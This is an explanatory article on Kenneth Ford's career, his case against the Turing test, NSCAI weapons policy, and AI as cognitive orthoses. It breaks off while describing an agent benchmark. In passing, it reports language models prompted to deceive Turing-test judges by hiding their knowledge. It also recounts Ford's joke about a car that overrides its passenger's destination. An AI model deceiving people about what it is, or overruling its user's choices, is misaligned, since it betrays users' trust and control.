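# Kenneth Ford on AI as an aid to human thought, and his case against fear of superhuman AI

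## Ford's career, his institute and his public roles

Kenneth M. Ford is an American computer scientist who co-founded the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit laboratory in Pensacola, Florida, and led it for more than 34 years. He believes that artificial intelligence should extend what people can do, and that the field went wrong when it set out to build machines that pass for people. He would prefer AI to stand for "amplified intelligence". He also believes that warnings of an AI catastrophe repeat an old pattern of fear about new technology, and that the ethical responsibility lies with the people who deploy a machine. He developed most of these views with others, especially Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist who studied how to express common sense in logic.

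The goal that Ford rejects comes from Alan Turing. In 1950 the British mathematician proposed to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its conversation from a person's, a proposal now known as the Turing test. Ford thinks it misdirected the field, as he wrote in the abstract of a 2016 talk, which appears in EMBC's *Kenneth Ford, Ph.D*, a speaker page for a biomedical engineering conference. He opened the abstract by remarking how quickly the argument over AI had changed. For decades critics had called AI impossible, but within about ten years others were calling it inevitable and a danger to the human race. The newer critics usually have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental abilities. Their gravest worry is existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The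 two ideas are separate, since someone may expect superintelligence and think it will be safe, or may fear that much weaker systems will do irreversible harm.

### The making of IHMC

Ford comes from Hampton, Virginia, and served in the US Navy. He started out as a philosophy major but took his first degree in management, then a master's in computer science at the University of West Florida in Pensacola. He earned his doctorate at Tulane University in New Orleans. *Amped Up* (Cardé, 2017), a profile for Tulane's magazine, gives the year as 1987, while other biographies give 1988. He joined the computer science faculty at West Florida, which he remembers in the university's alumni profile, *Dr. Ken Ford*, as supporting interdisciplinary work before it was fashionable.

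Around 1990, Ford and Alberto Cañas, a fellow computer scientist, started IHMC in a small office at the university. Official biographies tend to name only Ford as the founder. He is listed as a co-founder in the notes to *Ken Ford talks about AI, its critics, and research at IHMC* (2017), an episode of the institute's own podcast, STEM-Talk, and this fits the history better. By mid-2003, IHMC had more than 100 researchers and staff and was still part of the university. It later became an independent institute within Florida's state university system.

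Ford stepped down as chief executive in January 2025 and took emeritus status, according to *Dr. Ken Ford steps down as IHMC CEO*, a report on the Pensacola news site Rick's Blog. His successor, Morley Stone, trained as a biochemist and had been chief technology officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory and then head of research at Ohio State University.

Ford has kept arguing about AI in public since then. He and Kernagis devoted two episodes of *STEM-Talk*, in August and October 2026, to listeners' questions about AI. One listener asked about Evan Hubinger, a team lead at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade above 10 per cent.

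### What the early research asked

Ford entered the field when expert systems were its great commercial hope. These programs held a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, such as which disease to suspect given certain symptoms. Engineers got the rules by interviewing specialists. Ford rejected the view, held by many engineers, that these interviews extracted knowledge from the expert's head. He and Jeffrey Bradshaw edited *Knowledge Acquisition as Modeling* (1993), whose title summarizes his alternative. Experts cannot recite most of what they know because they have never put it into words, so the expert and engineer construct a model of how the work is done, try it on cases and revise it where it fails.

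One method Ford developed in those years borrowed a technique from the psychologist George Kelly. The expert looks at three cases at a time and names a way in which two are alike but differ from the third. Each answer yields a scale, such as sudden onset to gradual onset. The expert rates every case on it, and a program then searches the ratings for patterns that might serve as rules. The expert may never have thought in terms of that scale before the exercise, in which case there was no ready-made knowledge of it to extract.

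A model of this kind can still replace the person who helped build it, so the modelling view does not by itself favour supporting experts over automating them. But if the rules are a construction that has held up on the cases tried so far, someone who understands the work must stay involved to judge when the rules no longer fit.

The frame problem supported the same conclusion. Hayes and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, named it in 1969. It is the problem of how a reasoner knows what an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot carries a cup from the kitchen to a desk. A program that reasons in logic needs a statement that the cup is now on the desk, and some basis for concluding that the cup is still blue and the kitchen door still shut. Writing out everything that stays the same is impractical, since 100 actions and 1,000 facts could require up to 100,000 statements. A blanket rule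 that nothing else changes fails too, because the coffee in the cup has also moved. People handle such cases without noticing them, which was a practical reason to keep a person working alongside the rule-based programs of the time. Ford co-edited two volumes on the problem, *Reasoning Agents in a Dynamic World* (1991) with Hayes and *The Robot's Dilemma Revisited* (1996) with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn.

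*Expertise in Context* (1997), which Ford edited with Paul Feltovich and Robert Hoffman, is about the surroundings in which experts work. In a chapter with Neil Agnew and Hayes, Ford argued that expertise is partly social, in that people count as experts because a community selects and relies on them, and that communities have at times relied on quacks. Expert knowledge also depends on the colleagues, instruments and cases found in a workplace. Copying an expert's rules into a machine leaves these out, which is a reason to build tools that experts use where they already work. In the same years, Ford also wrote with Hayes and the philosopher Clark Glymour on "android epistemology", the study of knowledge and reasoning in any possible thinker, human or machine.

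### NASA and the advisory boards

In January 1997 NASA asked Ford to set up and direct a Center of Excellence in Information Technology at its Ames Research Center in California, where he also became associate director. He returned to IHMC in 1999. In 2002 President George W. Bush nominated him to the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, and the Senate confirmed him the following March. He joined the Air Force's scientific advisory board in 2005 and the NASA Advisory Council in 2007, which he chaired from October 2008 to October 2011. In 2012 he began a two-year term on the Defense Science Board. When the University of West Florida asked which of these posts stood out, he picked the National Science Board and the NASA chairmanship.

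### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. Its job was to advise the president and Congress on how to advance AI for national security and defence, according to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*. Congress asked it to consider subjects including competitiveness, foreign developments, workforce training, ethics and the risks of military use. Congress also gave it five definitions of AI, which C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* lists in full. One covers systems designed to think or act like a human, the conception of AI that Ford had been attacking for more than twenty years. Another covers systems designed to act rationally, which he would have found less objectionable.

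The commission had 15 members. Leaders in Congress from both parties chose twelve, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, picked Ford, as Inside Defense found in congressional records. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The NSCAI membership list also includes the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services. In a January 2019 article for C4ISRNET, Kelsey Atherton wrote that most of the members were already developing or buying the technology, and predicted that the industry would like their conclusions. That is a fair reason to scrutinise the report's calls for more spending, though it does not show that they were wrong. Ford called the group diverse. In an interview for WUWF's *National A. I. Commission Taps Local Tech Leader*, he counted three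 or four academic AI researchers like himself, four or five business leaders, and about as many people with experience in government policy. He also set aside talk of "machines run amok" and said that responsibility for the ethics of AI lies with the people who deploy it.

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021. In the commission's press release, reprinted as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), Ford called it an actionable path to an AI-enabled future. He therefore endorsed the whole report, but fifteen people reached consensus on the text, so the vote does not show which parts he would have written himself. At least one passage fits poorly with his other work. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* opens by saying that no comfortable historical comparison, not even electricity,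 captures what AI means for national security, whereas Ford has long reasoned about AI from the history of older technologies. The summary goes on to describe the dangers of cyber attacks, disinformation, cheap lethal drones and wars that escalate by accident, but it does not mention superintelligence.

The commissioners wanted AI adopted quickly. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The military would need shared digital infrastructure, a workforce comfortable with software, and faster purchasing, and it would have to retire weapons ill-suited to the new kind of war. The commission also asked the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in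 2026. It justified the timetable by arguing that China might overtake the United States within a decade, and that human operators without AI could not keep up with attacks that run at machine speed.

The chapter on testing gives reasons against such haste. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* begins by observing that AI systems are often brittle at the edge of what they can do, and that engineers struggle to predict where that edge lies. The commissioners concluded that methods for testing older systems were not good enough and that the government would need "an entirely new type" of testing, which would be continuous and cover how a system behaves with people and with other systems. Yet in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* they told senior defence officials to accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies, with a deadline four years away. They reconciled the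 two by treating testing as a condition of adoption, since commanders will not use machines they have no grounds to trust. They left the people in charge to decide how much confidence is enough in a given case. Work on the methods was still under way in the deadline year. The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, urges officials to involve testers from the start of development and to add mathematical proof techniques to physical trials.

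Parts of the report come close to what IHMC had long practised. Ford's entry in NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* lists human-centred computing among his interests, an approach that treats people and machines as one system to be designed and judged as a whole. The testing chapter calls for AI that complements human understanding, and for better ways to measure how a person and a machine perform together. It warns that people trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others. Ford took up the theme as a commissioner in a podcast interview, Eye on A.I.'s *Turning AI from a Tool to a Teammate with Ken Ford*. The title goes further than Ford did when he told WUWF that the technology was "merely a tool", and a teammate may raise different questions from a tool about who answers for a mistake.

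For weapons, the commissioners answered that question in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. They endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgement must be involved in decisions to take life in armed conflict, and they held that a person must answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Once a person authorises an attack on a target or group of targets, they would let the weapon complete the later steps alone. They thought it should stop for fresh authorisation more often in a city, where conditions change quickly and civilians are near, than under water or in space. They argued that requiring approval at each step might lead commanders to fall back on unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

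They also opposed a global treaty against autonomous weapons. States had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting another country's code, and Russia and China would probably sign without intending to comply. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* points out that many human rights and arms control groups disagree, because they doubt that fully autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war.

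The commissioners did not apply the argument from verification consistently, which weakens it. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* first recommends that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same pledge from Russia and China. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify these pledges either, but thought them worth having because they might calm fears on all sides. They seem to have treated the two cases differently because the nuclear pledge would restate existing American policy, while a ban on autonomous weapons would take away something the military wanted.

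The commissioners foresaw that competition between states could favour weapons that react faster and leave less time for human oversight. They let the degree of human involvement vary with the time available. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for defensive systems that must fire at once. ARI argues that with less time, the operator can become a rubber stamp.

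## Why Ford and Hayes rejected imitating people as the goal of AI

Ford made his fullest case against imitation in a 1995 paper with Hayes. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* urged their colleagues to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books". Hayes and Ford granted that the test had given the young field a vision and a first great challenge, but thought it had since become a burden. Hardly anyone was still working directly on passing it, and they admitted that a researcher who declared it an immediate goal would probably not be taken seriously. But they worried that it still influenced how people defined AI. A 1993 textbook by the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, for example, defined the field as the enterprise of building a system that could reliably pass the test.

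### The game Turing described

Turing began with a party game in which a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with a judge. Both claim to be the woman, and the judge has to decide which of them is. Turing then asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most readers have assumed that the judge must now tell a human from a machine, a version Hayes and Ford call the species test. They call the game as Turing worded it the gender test. In that game the judge is still looking for a man who is pretending to be a woman, and it may never occur to him that one of the players is a machine.

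Turing's text is more ambiguous than they suggest. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, a survey of fifty years of debate, point to a later passage in which a man takes the woman's part, leaving no woman in the game. Turing's sample questions also concern poetry, arithmetic and chess, which would reveal little about a player's sex. Saygin and colleagues think he included the woman to make the comparison fair, because the man and the machine are then both impostors. The machine does well if it deceives judges as often as the man does.

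Hayes and Ford also get the pass mark wrong. They say Turing required a machine to succeed 70 per cent of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular individuals, points out that the number comes from a separate forecast. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so the machine would have to fool only three judges in ten.

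Turing was gay when homosexuality was a crime in England, and in 1952 he accepted hormone injections to avoid prison. At the end of their paper, Ford and Hayes wrote that they suspected he deliberately chose sexual identity as the test's topic to make programmers think about what it means to be a human being among others. If he did, they conceded, AI need not reject his test as its ultimate goal, though they objected to it as a research target.

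### Problems with the test as an experiment

The Turing test succeeds when a judge finds no difference between a machine and a person, and psychology students learn early not to design experiments that succeed by finding no difference. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, the machine may be as intelligent as a person, or the judge may have asked poor questions. To rule out poor questions, somebody has to say which questions would expose a machine, and that reopens the argument about what intelligence is, which Turing had hoped to avoid.

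The outcome therefore depends on the judge. Hayes and Ford cite the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, separating crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A judge who knows this will look for it, so a good impostor has to know it too, along with every difference that linguists have yet to discover. What judges accept as human also changes with the technology. ELIZA, a 1960s program that replied by rearranging the user's own words, struck some of its first users as quite human. At the Loebner competition, a 1990s Turing test contest, judges rejected many programs at the first hint of ELIZA's style. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

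The game also doesn't measure partial progress. A man who sounds unfeminine in a tenth of his replies will lose nearly every time, much like one who does so in all of them. Whitby (1997) made the same complaint in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* and added that the test gives no hint of how to succeed.

To win, a player must also think about odd things. The machine has to work out how a woman would talk and then do that, rather than talk like a woman because it thinks like one. In the species test it must also hide any superhuman talent and persuade the judge that its human rival is the machine. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. Hayes and Ford wrote that a field that took this game as its goal would be building "an artificial con artist".

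The psychologist Stevan Harnad had already answered the charge of trickery in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). He dismisses the Loebner contest as scientifically trivial, since a machine that fools some judges for a few minutes proves nothing. He asks the reader to imagine a lifelong pen pal. Nobody would need to meet the pen pal to conclude that he had a mind. If a machine could keep up the same correspondence and no judge could ever tell it from a person, Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind, because people have no better evidence about one another. He would also test everything people can do in the physical world, partly because a pen pal without sight could not name the colour of a flower enclosed with a letter.

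A machine couldn't meet Harnad's standard by keeping up an act for a short time, although nobody could finish checking a lifetime of letters against every possible judge. Harnad was also asking when we should credit a machine with a mind, whereas Hayes and Ford were asking what engineers should try to build. Someone could agree that a machine meeting his standard should be credited with a mind and still see no use for it.

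The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that people underrated the test's difficulty. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) proposed questions that draw on associations people form by living in a human body and culture. An interrogator might ask how well the name "Flugly" would suit a film star or a teddy bear, or how pleasant a hospital corridor smells on a scale of one to ten. She would first ask a large sample of people the same questions, then pick the player whose answers were closer to theirs. She could also ask both players to press their palms together, fold down the middle fingers and try to part the ring fingers, which people cannot do in that position.

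French accepted that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thought a machine that had not lived a human life had almost no chance of passing. He therefore agreed with Hayes and Ford that the test is too human-centred to measure intelligence in general. But his procedure does meet one of their complaints, because it measures the distance between a machine's answers and the survey as a number, which could shrink as machines improve.

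### Useful machines that would fail

Hayes and Ford's practical objection was that the world already has plenty of people, and "well-proven ways of making more of them". Engineers value machines that do what people cannot or would rather not do, but such machines fail by the standard of the Turing test. Critics called expert systems brittle because they worked only in their intended domain, but Hayes and Ford thought nobody would make that complaint about most machines. They looked forward to owning several "idiot savants" for mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. Cameras, copiers and cars already used AI techniques, but their makers seldom called them intelligent, so AI got no credit. Researchers in machine vision, who could make progress without building a whole artificial person, tended to stop thinking of their work as AI.

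It is hard to say how much of this the test caused. Hayes and Ford give examples, such as a 1994 article in *The Atlantic* that called AI a backwater because no program could converse convincingly, but they don't measure the test's effect. According to Whitby, the test had distracted mainly philosophers since 1973. If so, it can have done little to misdirect laboratories in the 1990s. A specialised product may also lose the label "AI" simply because it has become familiar.

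### Flight without feathers

Hayes and Ford took their alternative from the history of aviation. Copying every feature of a bird made sense at first, because inventors did not know whether the feathers, the flapping or the beak kept it in the air. Progress came when they stopped trying to resemble birds and pursued separate functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, lateral stability, and control of pitch and yaw as distinct problems and solved them one at a time, using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins. Experiments with artificial flyers also advanced the theory by revealing the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, which people could only then recognise in a gull's wing.

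Hayes and Ford expected AI to surpass human intelligence in some ways and fall short of it in others, just as aircraft fly far faster and higher than any bird but cannot land on a branch. Making an AI pass for a person would be like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

However, Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers controlled their gliders by twisting the wings. Hayes and Ford accept that engineers still look to birds for inspiration. They object only to measuring success by likeness to a bird. Harnad drew the opposite lesson from flight. He argued that a plane that can only taxi or fall is not a plane, and that a machine with only part of human ability falls short in the same way. But an airliner has the full ability to fly without flying like a bird, so his comparison supports requiring machines to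 have full human ability more than it supports requiring them to be indistinguishable from people.

Ford and Hayes devoted a 1998 article, "On Computational Wings", to the analogy. Ford reused the title for his 2016 talk, and in the abstract published by EMBC he extended the comparison from engineering to theory. The laws of aerodynamics hold for any wing, natural or artificial. He proposed that laws of thought likewise hold for any reasoner, whether a person, a machine or the two working together, and that computation may be the air that lifts "the wings of thought". This part of the analogy is still mostly a hope. An engineer can calculate the lift of a new wing before anyone builds it, but nobody has a comparable theory for predicting which problems a new reasoning system will solve.

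### Android epistemology

Ford's interest in reasoners of every kind also led to two books. *Android Epistemology* (Ford, Glymour and Hayes, 1995) collects sixteen essays by philosophers and computer scientists. Its publisher describes the subject as including belief, desire and action as well as knowledge. Epistemologists have traditionally asked what people can know and how they come to know it. Once the question covers every machine someone might build, the human mind is one design among many, and there is no special reason to make it the standard.

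Ford, Glymour and Hayes (2006), in *Thinking about android epistemology*, updated the collection. McCarty (2022), in *android epistemology*, a post to a humanities mailing list, lists its seventeen chapters, the second of which is "On Computational Wings". Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, writes on the machine as mind. The philosopher Margaret Boden asks whether a robot could be creative and whether people would know if it were. Another chapter is titled "Only Androids Can be Ethical". A section on the frame problem includes Daniel Dennett's "Cognitive Wheels", his term for designs that do a mental job well in a way no living thing does, as a wheel does the work of legs. Hayes and Ford would be content with a cognitive wheel if it worked, but a psychologist trying to explain people would not.

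### Language models take the test

Hayes and Ford thought human conversation might always be beyond computers, and Whitby thought a machine would probably never pass the Turing test. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have since passed it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report experiments that they first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego for one study and 158 people online for another to play the species test. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used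 slang. A third study, with 205 people recruited online, used 15-minute games. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | yes | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | no | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | not tested |
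| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | not tested |

Other experiments used different settings. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with one partner each time. They correctly guessed whether the partner was a person or a bot in 68 per cent of games, but in only 60 per cent when it was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that AI passed a Turing test in Finnish, in a small experiment that 36 people completed. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in groups where everyone was both player and judge, and participants sometimes mistook a model for a human.

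These results weaken the objection about detecting nothing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that their interrogators could spot a poor imitation, and they could. Interrogators also judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time, which is well above chance, so they were responding to a difference between the model and the real people, even though they misinterpreted it. Scores ranged from 21 to 73 per cent, so repeated games can measure partial success, which Hayes and Ford did not expect.

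Their point about the judge has held up much better. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original interrogators had identified the human in 55 per cent of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of AI writing, in 89 per cent. GPTZero did badly against ELIZA, which Claude identified every time. The automated judges may have had an advantage, because their training could have included text from the models they were judging, but whether the machines passed still depended on the judge.

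Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, examined why people miss the difference between human and AI answers. They showed 3,824 people a short story and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. People became much worse at picking the human answer, with their sensitivity falling from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5, on a scale where zero means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge. People still treated length as a mark of AI even though GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not longer than human ones, much as the Loebner judges had relied on what they remembered of ELIZA.

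French's prediction has fared worse, although none of these experiments used his full procedure, which includes a prior survey. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective, probably because machines can learn a good deal about having a body from all that people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

The scores don't measure usefulness well, as Hayes and Ford would have predicted. ELIZA, which can do little except keep a conversation going, did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write programs and translate. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and made small talk in 61 per cent. Deception also remains central to the test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said that for the models it is "a game about lying".

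### Imitation as a way of learning

The way developers built these systems is harder to reconcile with the paper. Hayes and Ford held that reproducing human intelligence was unnecessary for the science and insufficient for the technology. The developers of language models started with a very direct form of imitation, training a network to predict text that people had written. To predict the text well, the network had to learn much of what the text depends on, including facts, grammar and the steps of arguments. This training in imitation also produced a network that could translate, summarise and write programs.

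Copying human behaviour was a far better route to general ability than Ford and Hayes thought, but they had never ruled it out as a method. In 1995, when researchers were arguing over whether statistical translation based on large collections of text counted as AI, they replied that there should be no arbitrary limits on technique: "If it works, or seems plausible, try it." They rejected resemblance to people as the measure of success, and developers have mostly rejected it too. After the first stage of training, developers train models to follow instructions and give correct answers. When GPT-4.5 took a Turing test without being told to adopt a persona, judges correctly picked the real person nearly two times in three.

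But making an AI useful can also make it better at imitating people. Hayes and Ford believed that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless", and they expected that passing the Turing test would take a special effort at impersonation. For GPT-4.5, that effort was a page of instructions. The training that made the model useful had also given it most of what it needed to pass as a person.

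Ford and Hayes were more accurate in predicting that a program assembled from AI techniques would be superhuman in some respects and "curiously inept in others". Single models have also shown this unevenness. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much better than people at recognising AI text but worse at explaining how it did so. Its explanations cited greater detail as a sign of AI, but its choices showed that it treated detail as a sign of a human author. Jones and Bergen found that ignorance was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model has to conceal how much it knows to pass.

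## AI as glasses for the mind: what Ford means by orthoses and prostheses

Ford wanted engineers to judge a machine by how much better a person thinks with it than without it, rather than by whether it resembles a person. His model is a pair of glasses, which improve sight without resembling an eye. In *Cognitive Orthoses* (2015), Ford, Hayes, Glymour and James Allen, a computer scientist who works on language, made such aids to thought a principal goal of applied AI.

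Ford's terms "orthosis" and "prosthesis" come from medicine. An orthosis helps correct or amplify an ability the user already has, while a prosthesis replaces a missing ability. Glasses are an orthosis for sight. A cognitive orthosis does the same for a mental ability such as memory or reasoning, and a cognitive prosthesis does mental work its user cannot do.

The same object can therefore be an orthosis or a prosthesis, depending on who uses it. A shopping list is an orthosis for someone with an ordinary memory and closer to a prosthesis for someone whose memory has failed. Ford and his co-authors thought older people would especially benefit from such aids, because memory and abstract reasoning change with age and small strokes can damage them further. They wanted devices to both enhance and restore these abilities.

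The line between orthosis and prosthesis is blurred even in their own examples. They call the abacus an arithmetical prosthesis, yet most people who use one can add. A merchant who can add three numbers in his head but not forty has the ability or lacks it, depending on how one describes the task.

Ford and colleagues also argued that how well a device fits its user matters more to performance than any other single feature. Some human limits are much the same in everyone, so one design will suit nearly all users, which they call species fit. Nearly everyone forgets a long list, for example, and writing one down helps almost anyone who can read. Other devices need individual fit, as glasses need the right prescription. They give no measurements to show that fit matters most, and good fit cannot make up for every flaw, such as a translation aid getting every third sentence wrong.

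### Designing the person and the machine together

Nobody can measure how well a machine fits its user by testing the machine alone. Ford and Hayes developed this point with Robert Hoffman, a psychologist at IHMC who studies experts, under the name human-centred computing. In *The Triples Rule* (2002), Hoffman, Hayes, Ford and the psychologist Peter Hancock argued that designers should analyse the person, the machine and the setting in which they work as one unit. A faster alarm system may make a control room worse if it gives the operators more warnings than they can read.

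William Clancey, who led work on human-centred computing at NASA's Ames centre, says the field is to software engineering what architecture is to building. In *Human-Centered Computing*, he describes its speciality as deciding what to build, which requires studying how people think and work before anyone writes the program.

CmapTools, IHMC's best-known software, is a modest example. Cañas and his colleagues developed it for drawing concept maps, a technique that the educational researcher Joseph Novak introduced in the 1970s. The user puts concepts in boxes and joins them with labelled lines, so that "plants" and "sunlight", joined by a line labelled "need", form a statement. Hoffman and his colleagues used such maps to record what weather forecasters at Pensacola's naval air station knew about the local weather.

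A concept map fits Ford's definition of an orthosis. Users supply the facts and draw the conclusions themselves, and the software lets them see their thinking laid out and notice a missing link. *Studying and Constructing Concept Maps* (Schroeder et al., 2018) combined 142 comparisons involving 11,814 learners and found that students who worked with maps outscored those who learned in other ways by an average of 0.58 standard deviations. The gain was larger for students who made their own maps (0.72) than for those who studied maps made by someone else (0.43).

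Exoskeletons are harder to classify. In 2011 IHMC engineers described Mina, a pair of motorised leg braces, as a robotic orthosis for paraplegics. Two people with complete spinal injuries walked in it on crutches at about 0.2 metres per second, far below ordinary walking speed. The engineers followed medical usage, in which an orthosis supports a limb and a prosthesis replaces one. By Ford's definition Mina is a prosthesis, because its users had lost the ability to walk. Someone with weak legs could wear the same machine as an orthosis. NASA and IHMC also built X1, a 26-kilogram exoskeleton that can either assist the wearer's legs or resist them so that an astronaut can exercise. Neither definition covers the resisting mode, which makes movement harder in order to preserve the wearer's strength.

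### The robot in the DARPA challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, held the final of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. It wanted robots that could enter a disaster site too dangerous for people. Each had an hour to complete eight tasks, worth one point apiece:

- drive a vehicle
- get out of it
- open a door and go through
- turn a valve
- cut a hole in a wall with a power tool
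- complete a surprise task
- cross rubble or clear debris
- climb stairs

IHMC's team wrote the software for Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. The robot scored all eight points in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. A team from the South Korean university KAIST also scored eight but finished about six minutes sooner, so IHMC came second and won $1 million.

The operators sat out of sight of the course, and DARPA repeatedly interrupted their main data link, so they could not steer every joint by hand. The robot kept its own balance, and an operator marked the valve by fitting a virtual valve over it in a three-dimensional picture built from the robot's sensors. The software then proposed footsteps and arm movements and showed a preview, which the operator could correct before the robot moved.

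*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method behind this division of labour. For each step of a task, the designers list what the machine can do alone, what the person can do alone, and where one could help the other. Each partner must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it. Here, the operators judged the scene remotely while the robot acted in it. The comparison with glasses doesn't cover this kind of partnership, because glasses never propose a next step.

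### From tool to teammate

The 2015 article ends with the prediction that computers will be our "amplifiers and teammates". In a later interview with Eye on A.I., Ford discussed making the tool a teammate and freeing AI research from government bureaucracy.

But Ford did not want a machine with a will of its own. He told Cardé in 2017 that nobody would want a truly autonomous car. If he asked it to take him for a martini, it might decide that he had already drunk enough and take him for a pizza. He preferred the term "self-driving", which means only that the computer physically controls the car, while the passenger still decides where to go.

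The joke suggests that the two descriptions can be reconciled if the machine chooses the means, such as the route, and the person chooses the end. Several of Ford's colleagues had worked out a fuller account by 2004. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that members of a team must agree to work together, share enough background to understand one another, and be able to predict and direct one another's actions. Human teammates also overrule one another at times, as a good friend might by taking the car keys from a drunk colleague. Ford wanted a teammate without the authority to overrule him, so he meant less by the word than people usually do.

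In the same profile, Ford described another system that already did more on its own than glasses do. Yorick Wilks, an IHMC researcher, was leading work on an on-screen character, a talking dog in a wig, designed to keep Alzheimer's patients company. If a patient mentioned a family holiday in Morocco, the program would look up the country and ask whether they had visited the old quarter of Fez. The question might prompt a memory, as an orthosis should, but the program also takes part in the conversation.

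Other researchers draw the distinction differently. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, separate extending a mind from outsourcing its work. A person who gives a program a novel and gets back a translation has outsourced the work, while one who works through the text with the program, correcting its mistakes, has extended an ability. They think a program must lack autonomy to count as an extension. Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, uses Ford's terms in a similar sense, but he classifies a system by how it works with people, whereas Ford classifies it by what the user can already do. Nirenburg calls a system prosthetic if it works independently and leaves a person to edit the result, and orthotic if it collaborates, asking the translator about difficult passages and learning how much help that translator wants. He would therefore consider a system that works as a good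 teammate an ideal orthosis, while Hernández-Orallo and Vold would not count it as an extension.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, would drop the idea of AI as a teammate. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he imagines people working with one another and staying in charge of the technology.

One concept can cover both glasses and teammates only if "amplify" means that the person and machine together get more done. In that sense, hiring an accountant amplifies a client's ability to do accounts, even if the client learns nothing and understands less each year. But Ford's definitions refer to the user's own ability, which a teammate with enough initiative can leave unchanged.

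### An agent that completes the whole job

The problem arises in practice with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including floor plans, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent received the client's brief and files and produced the work. Three evaluators then compared it with the professional's version and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and would be accepted by a reasonable client.

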